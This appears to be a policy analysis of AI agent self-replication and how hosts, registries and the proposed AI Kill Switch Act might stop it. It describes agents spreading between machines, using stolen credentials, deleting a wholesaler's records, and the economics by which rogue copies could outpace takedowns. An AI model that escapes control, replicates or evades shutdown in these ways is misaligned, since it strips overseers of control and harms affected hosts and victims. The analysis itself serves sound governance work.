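The UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench in 2025 to measure whether agents could copy themselves without help. RepliBench divides the problem into obtaining a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it running. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 groups, where a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. This measure is lenient because, if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of them would solve a task about half the time.

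The models AISI tested could rent servers from cloud providers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

Identity checks were one of the main obstacles, but only where hosts carried them out. The American rule that would require them is still a proposal. Bankless describes Conway Cloud as having no identity check. With Cloudflare's tool, a person signs in before the agent starts. The DN42 agent didn't have to pass a check either, because its operator had given it a working AWS account.

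Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, and agents have since obtained computing without renting it. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) discusses a study of an agent that spreads from one computer to another and runs on the machines it takes over. Clark puts its success rate for a complete attack at about 37%, which worries him. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents used exposed passwords and keys to work from other people's accounts. Checks on new customers would not have prevented either case, because neither involved a new customer signing up.

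### METR's argument and the evidence since

In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued that a large population of agents operating outside human control could be hard to shut down. The agents would have their own copy of a model's weights, so no model provider could switch them off. They would earn money, buy computing power and spread across many hidden groups of machines, and the authorities could close some groups without finding the rest. METR found no decisive barrier to this, but its argument depends on assumptions about money, the supply of computing power and how well hosts would cooperate.

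#### Money

METR estimated that agents with 5% of the market in a common kind of email fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Honest work looked much less promising at the time. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test on real freelance projects in which the best agent had produced acceptable work for only 2.5% of projects. Newer models complete far more of them. However, the strongest models are commercial, so a provider could cancel the account of an agent that relied on one for income. An agent working as a freelancer would also have to find clients and keep an account on a platform that pays out.

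Agents with wallets have a poor record so far. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveys projects that advertise cryptocurrency investment agents and finds that the vast majority do not trade autonomously. Holders of the projects' tokens lost $191.7 million in total, according to The Defiant (*IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous*). Qu and colleagues note that most self-funding agents have depended on issuing joke cryptocurrencies, and that this income can vanish when a platform changes its policy.

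Qu and colleagues set out two conditions for an agent to survive without a sponsor. Expected revenue must at least cover operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_op

Here R is revenue over some period and C_op is the cost of the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts over the same period. To survive takedowns as well, the agent must start new copies faster than hosts remove them:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

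One agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, according to its creator's LinkedIn post. Another model reportedly costs roughly a dollar an hour to run. If the agent used that model and a $12-a-month server, its costs would come to about $171 a week, leaving $29. It would need almost six weeks to save enough to run a second copy for one week. If hosts removed the average copy sooner than that, the population of copies would shrink.

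These figures favour the hosts, but fraud could easily reverse the result, because an agent on a stolen account pays nothing for its server until someone notices the theft. At the same cost per agent, $100 million a year would keep about 11,000 agents running.

#### Computing supply

Small servers are easy to get, as Conway and the resellers show, but an agent that runs its own model needs much more computing power. Sixteen processors for one of the most capable models would cost about $280,000 a year, assuming $2 an hour each. Many agents could share these processors to reduce the cost per agent, but they would all lose their model if its host switched it off. Using a smaller model would let the agents spread out more widely, but they would be less capable.

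Freely downloadable models, such as the one Hugging Face used in its investigation, are now good enough to make this more plausible than it was in 2024. Agents that still call a commercial model are much easier to stop than the takedown formula implies, because the formula uses a steady removal rate, while a model provider can halt thousands of copies at once by canceling one shared account.

#### Cooperation among hosts

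METR's pessimism about the authorities fits the record of 2026 fairly well. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed days to connect their evidence, although both wanted to find the culprit. Separate hosts would each see one customer's server and have no routine way to learn that a competitor had removed the same agent an hour earlier. An agent removed by a strict host could also move to one that ignores complaints, as spammers did. Qu and colleagues recommend watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental, but a single host can do this only on its own network.

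The agents of 2026 were much less independent than those in METR's scenario, though. The agents in the Hugging Face attack all depended on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could have stopped every one of them. No single company could do that in METR's scenario, so investigators would have to find each group of machines and persuade its host to act.

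## Registering agents: the 2026 proposals and the email precedent

Several proposals would help hosts recognise an agent that another host has removed. Each agent would have an identifier, a credential linked to a record of who is responsible for it. A host could check the identifier before renting out a server and refuse any agent that had drawn a serious complaint. Email went through a similar change in 2024, when the largest mailbox companies began requiring bulk senders to prove which domain their messages came from. This reduced forgery, but plenty of spam remained.

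### One agent, from registration to removal

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) published their proposal in August, after a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. Under the proposal, an independent registry would record the person or company responsible for an agent and issue the agent a pseudonymous identifier. They compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but can lead investigators to a person. They think industry could start with existing technical standards, without a new law or government body.

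If the operator had registered the agent before it deleted the wholesaler's order records, the registry would hold the operator's name and a profile of the agent. The profile would list the AI model the agent uses, the tests that model has been through and what the operator has authorised the agent to do.

The agent then rents a server. Under the proposal, the other party to a transaction decides how much to check. It can ignore identity, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask the registry for parts of the profile. Hadfield and colleagues name renting AI chips, opening bank accounts and synthesising biological materials as activities risky enough to justify asking for more. They do not discuss ordinary servers, so applying the scheme to a $12 server goes beyond what they propose. A host might confirm the identifier, check that the agent is allowed to spend money, and record which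 server it rented.

The complaint is also an extension. The wholesaler's logs contain an internet address and a time but no agent identifier, so the wholesaler would complain to the host, as it would today, and the host would look up the identifier in its rental records. A registry cannot turn off a server, so the host would still have to block the attack itself.

The proposal includes a way to trace the operator. A neutral third party could hold the operator's details and release them only through legal process after an agent has caused harm. The wholesaler would then have somebody to sue, if the registration was genuine. But legal process can take weeks, which is too long to save the order records.

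Hadfield and colleagues mention standards for revocable authority but do not describe how a registry would withdraw an identifier. Withdrawal may be the most useful step for hosts, because every host that checked the registry could then refuse the agent. The operator would need a quick way to appeal, since a registry's mistake could shut it out of every participating host at once, rather than just take away its server at one host.

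The proposal protects privacy with "pairwise" identifiers, which could make it harder for hosts to cooperate. In existing login systems, pairwise identifiers are different for each company, even when the user is the same. If the registry worked this way, DigitalOcean and Hetzner could not tell from their own records that they had rented servers to the same agent. They would have to go through the registry to warn each other about it.

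### What other proposals would ask of a host

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had already described most parts of the 2026 proposals. It distinguishes between linking an agent to a legal person, certifying facts about the agent, and giving each running copy an ID. An ID could show that several agents doing parts of a harmful task all came from the same original, which an internet address cannot do reliably.

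Chan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could check whether a cloud provider runs only agents that have met certain safety standards. They doubt this would achieve much if many users modify and deploy their own agents, as customers of bare servers can. Such an audit would suit a managed platform better, because the host supplies the software.

Another proposal would separate agents' traffic from other traffic, for example by giving agents their own block of internet addresses. Hosts could do this, since they assign addresses to customers. If a harmful agent began to spread, websites could block those addresses without blocking people. But customers would have to disclose that they were running agents, so websites would need to offer something in return, such as permission to make more requests.

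Chan's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* argues that private companies will build most of this infrastructure because it makes agents more useful to customers. A host would therefore adopt identifiers only if it saw a benefit. Chan says governments should monitor whether private systems are secure, compatible and fair to all agents, and should let agents' users prove their official identity, which only governments can make possible. Chan expects companies to have weaker incentives to prevent risks that customers do not consider when they buy. Harm to strangers from an agent on a rented server is one such risk, so the same reasoning could support an obligation on hosts, although Chan does not propose one.

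*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), published in November, proposes the most demanding scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Governments would require agents to register before taking part in the economy, as they do for companies and vehicles. Each agent's registration would link to contracts written partly in code, and software would check significant actions against those contracts before the agent took them. A host that joined the scheme would refuse unregistered agents. An operator's contracts could also specify how many copies of itself an agent may make and which hosts may run them.

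When an agent loses its authority, AULA notifies the companies the agent deals with, and a company that misses the notice stops accepting the agent's credential when it expires. If credentials lasted an hour, a host that missed the notice could keep renting servers to the agent for up to an hour, ample time to set up a replacement. But the registrar could also refuse new registrations from the same person, which an ordinary host cannot do across the industry.

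AULA is still a design. Blycha and colleagues have not yet written the detailed technical specification for how an agent would present its authority. They also have a commercial interest in the idea, because their firm maintains the protocols.

### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC verify

Email was built to let a sender write any address in the "From" line, so a criminal could easily pose as a bank. Engineers developed three checks against this between the early 2000s and 2012.

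| Check | What the receiving company can verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SPF (Sender Policy Framework) | The domain in the message's return address has authorised the sending server | The reader may see a different domain in the "From" line |
| DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) | A domain has signed the message, and nobody has altered the signed parts | The signing domain may differ from the one in the "From" line |
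| DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) | SPF or DKIM has passed for a domain that matches the "From" line | The domain's owner may be a criminal |

SPF, DKIM and DMARC all use records that a domain's owner publishes in the domain name system. The SPF record lists the servers that may send the domain's mail. The DKIM record contains a key that anyone can use to check the signatures on that mail. The DMARC record states whether receivers should deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail the DMARC check, and where to send reports.

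If a criminal forges a bank's address from a rented server, the server is not on the bank's list and cannot produce the bank's signature. Gmail can then reject the message, as the bank has requested. But if the criminal registers a similar-looking domain and publishes the right records for it, the same message passes all three checks.

### How mailbox companies made the checks compulsory

For years many senders did not use these checks, because their mail arrived anyway. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would have to use all three from February 2024. Google applied the rule to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. It also required an easy way to unsubscribe and a spam complaint rate below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer mailboxes in May 2025.

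Senders complied because they needed access to those mailboxes. CircleID's *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing* credits this tactic with bringing near-universal adoption. It is an opinion article by an education-technology founder who has written a proposed standard of this kind for AI.

Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, but security companies still classed nearly half of the world's email that year as spam. Spammers had begun publishing SPF records soon after SPF appeared. Mail from a hacked account also passes the checks, because it comes from the real domain.

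The checks help against spam mainly because criminals can't easily forge a domain that uses them, so a mailbox company can judge new mail by the domain's past behaviour. A spammer who ruins one domain's reputation has to buy another domain and start without a good record. Agent identifiers could work the same way, but a newly registered agent would be as hard to judge as a new domain.

Strict checks also hurt legitimate users. In 2014, Yahoo disrupted mailing lists across the internet when it asked receivers to reject mail that failed DMARC. A list forwards a subscriber's message from its own server and often adds a footer, so the message can fail both SPF and DKIM.

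### Who could make agents register?

Gmail had unusual power because it controls the only way to reach its users' inboxes. Spam annoys those users, which gave Gmail a reason to use that power. A cloud host is on the sending side. The people its customers harm usually have no contract with it, and a customer who dislikes its rules can rent elsewhere.

Companies that protect websites, such as Cloudflare, are in a position closer to Gmail's because they receive agents' requests on behalf of many sites. A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth lets a program sign its web requests, much as DKIM lets a domain sign its mail. Chan suggests that platforms could block agents that don't identify themselves, though Cloudflare does not plan a blanket ban.

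Even a website determined to enforce agent identifiers cannot require one from every visitor, because many visitors are people, and an agent may be able to pass as a person. Gmail did not face this problem because it can require authentication for every message from a bulk sender, whoever wrote it. Chan and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with ordinary software, which has no agent ID.

The largest hosts could act together on the sending side. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google all required identifiers, many legitimate operators would probably register. But these companies don't always know which customers run agents, so they would have to ask everyone, as they would under the American proposal to identify foreign cloud customers. Operators who wanted to avoid the question could use a bulletproof host.

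Model providers could require an identifier before answering an agent's requests, and they would know more about what the agent was doing. This would not affect agents that run freely downloadable models. CircleID's article suggests that governments could use their purchasing power as leverage, as the mailbox companies used access to inboxes. That might persuade companies that sell AI to governments, but not a criminal who rents one server and has no government contract.

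### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before the American Congress would create a power to stop AI systems without registering agents. Under the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order certain companies to restrict or shut down their systems. A company must meet all of these conditions for the bill to bind it:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, or it operates a product that incorporates such a system.
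- It makes the system available to others, for example through a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from running, suspend particular users and shut the system down. The department could issue an emergency order after any of these incidents, unless it happened during structured testing:

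- interference with a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The loss-of-control trigger requires no minimum amount of damage, so it might cover an agent that broke into the wholesaler's system unprompted. The order would have to be proportionate. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations.

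The bill does not apply to a host that only rents out servers, because the host's customers operate the AI. It could apply to a host that also sells access to large models. AWS, for example, would probably qualify if it earned enough from a covered model on its Bedrock service. It would then have to be able to cut off the model behind a harmful agent, but the bill would not require it to turn off the agent's server. DigitalOcean's model service is probably too small to qualify.

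This leaves a gap for freely downloadable models. Their developers cannot stop a copy running on a stranger's rented server. The host could, but the bill would not give the department the power to make it do so. The department must update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, taking into account how developers release their models, so a later rule might cover more hosts.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the attack on Hugging Face as one of the problems the bill addresses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and that the bill excludes incidents in testing. The sponsors could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agents had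 left. However, the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. PRIA's bill tracker, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists twelve cosponsors from both parties. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, after which the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

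### Copies, false names and agents that never register

Copying is a problem for any registry because an operator can copy an agent in seconds, along with its credential, and 200 agents might then present the same identifier. Hadfield and colleagues want registries to track copies and their permissions, even for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds, but they do not explain how. Under AULA, each copy would need its own registration and a credential derived from the original's, so cancelling the original credential would cancel them all. Blycha and colleagues would make credentials harder to steal by keeping them in special hardware, which the host would have to provide on a rented server.

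False registration may be harder to prevent. A criminal could use a stolen identity or pay somebody to register. The registry might not check registrations closely, especially if registrants paid its fees. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, later TrustARC, a company that often certified websites' privacy policies without checking. A 2009 study found that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those without its certificate. Blycha and colleagues would require registrars to be independent of AI companies and answerable to a court or regulator.

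Even a registry that criminals can sometimes fool would raise their costs. Suppose a false registration costs $50. A spammer who needed a thousand a day would pay $50,000 a day, which might ruin the business, but someone planning a single $50,000 theft would hardly notice the $50. Registration, like email authentication, is therefore likely to work better against abuse that depends on volume.

A registry would also collect sensitive information. If hosts queried it at every rental, it could build up a record of where each person's agents ran. A leak could expose whistleblowers or show criminals which agents were worth attacking. Pseudonyms and legal controls on disclosure reduce this risk. AULA would also let hosts check a credential against a stored copy of the registry's signed records, so they would not need to query the registry at every rental. Chan and colleagues accept that linking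 agents to people will not be appropriate in every case.

Registration could particularly burden small developers. A student trying out an agent on a $12 server may have no lawyer to prepare the contracts that AULA relies on, while a large company can spread the cost over thousands of agents. Hadfield and colleagues address this by keeping checks optional and making them stricter only for riskier transactions. Blycha and colleagues describe a three-level scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Basic registration would only assign an identifier, while full registration would require a bond, which is money set aside in case the agent causes harm. A host could accept basic registration for a small server and ask for full registration before renting out hundreds of AI chips, but an agent can do serious damage from a small server too.

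The agents most likely to cause harm may never register. OpenAI and Hugging Face might have connected their evidence sooner in July if the attacking agents had carried identifiers, but the agents had no reason to show them and were working partly through other people's accounts. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which a freely downloadable model copied itself to all eight machines on a test network in four of five trials, though the researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into. An agent that can take over machines like this does not need a host to accept it as a customer.

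Blycha and colleagues reply that such an agent would still have trouble buying servers, receiving payments or selling its work if the companies it approached refused unregistered agents. Each company that did so would leave the agent with fewer options. For now, sellers such as Conway do not ask for an identifier.
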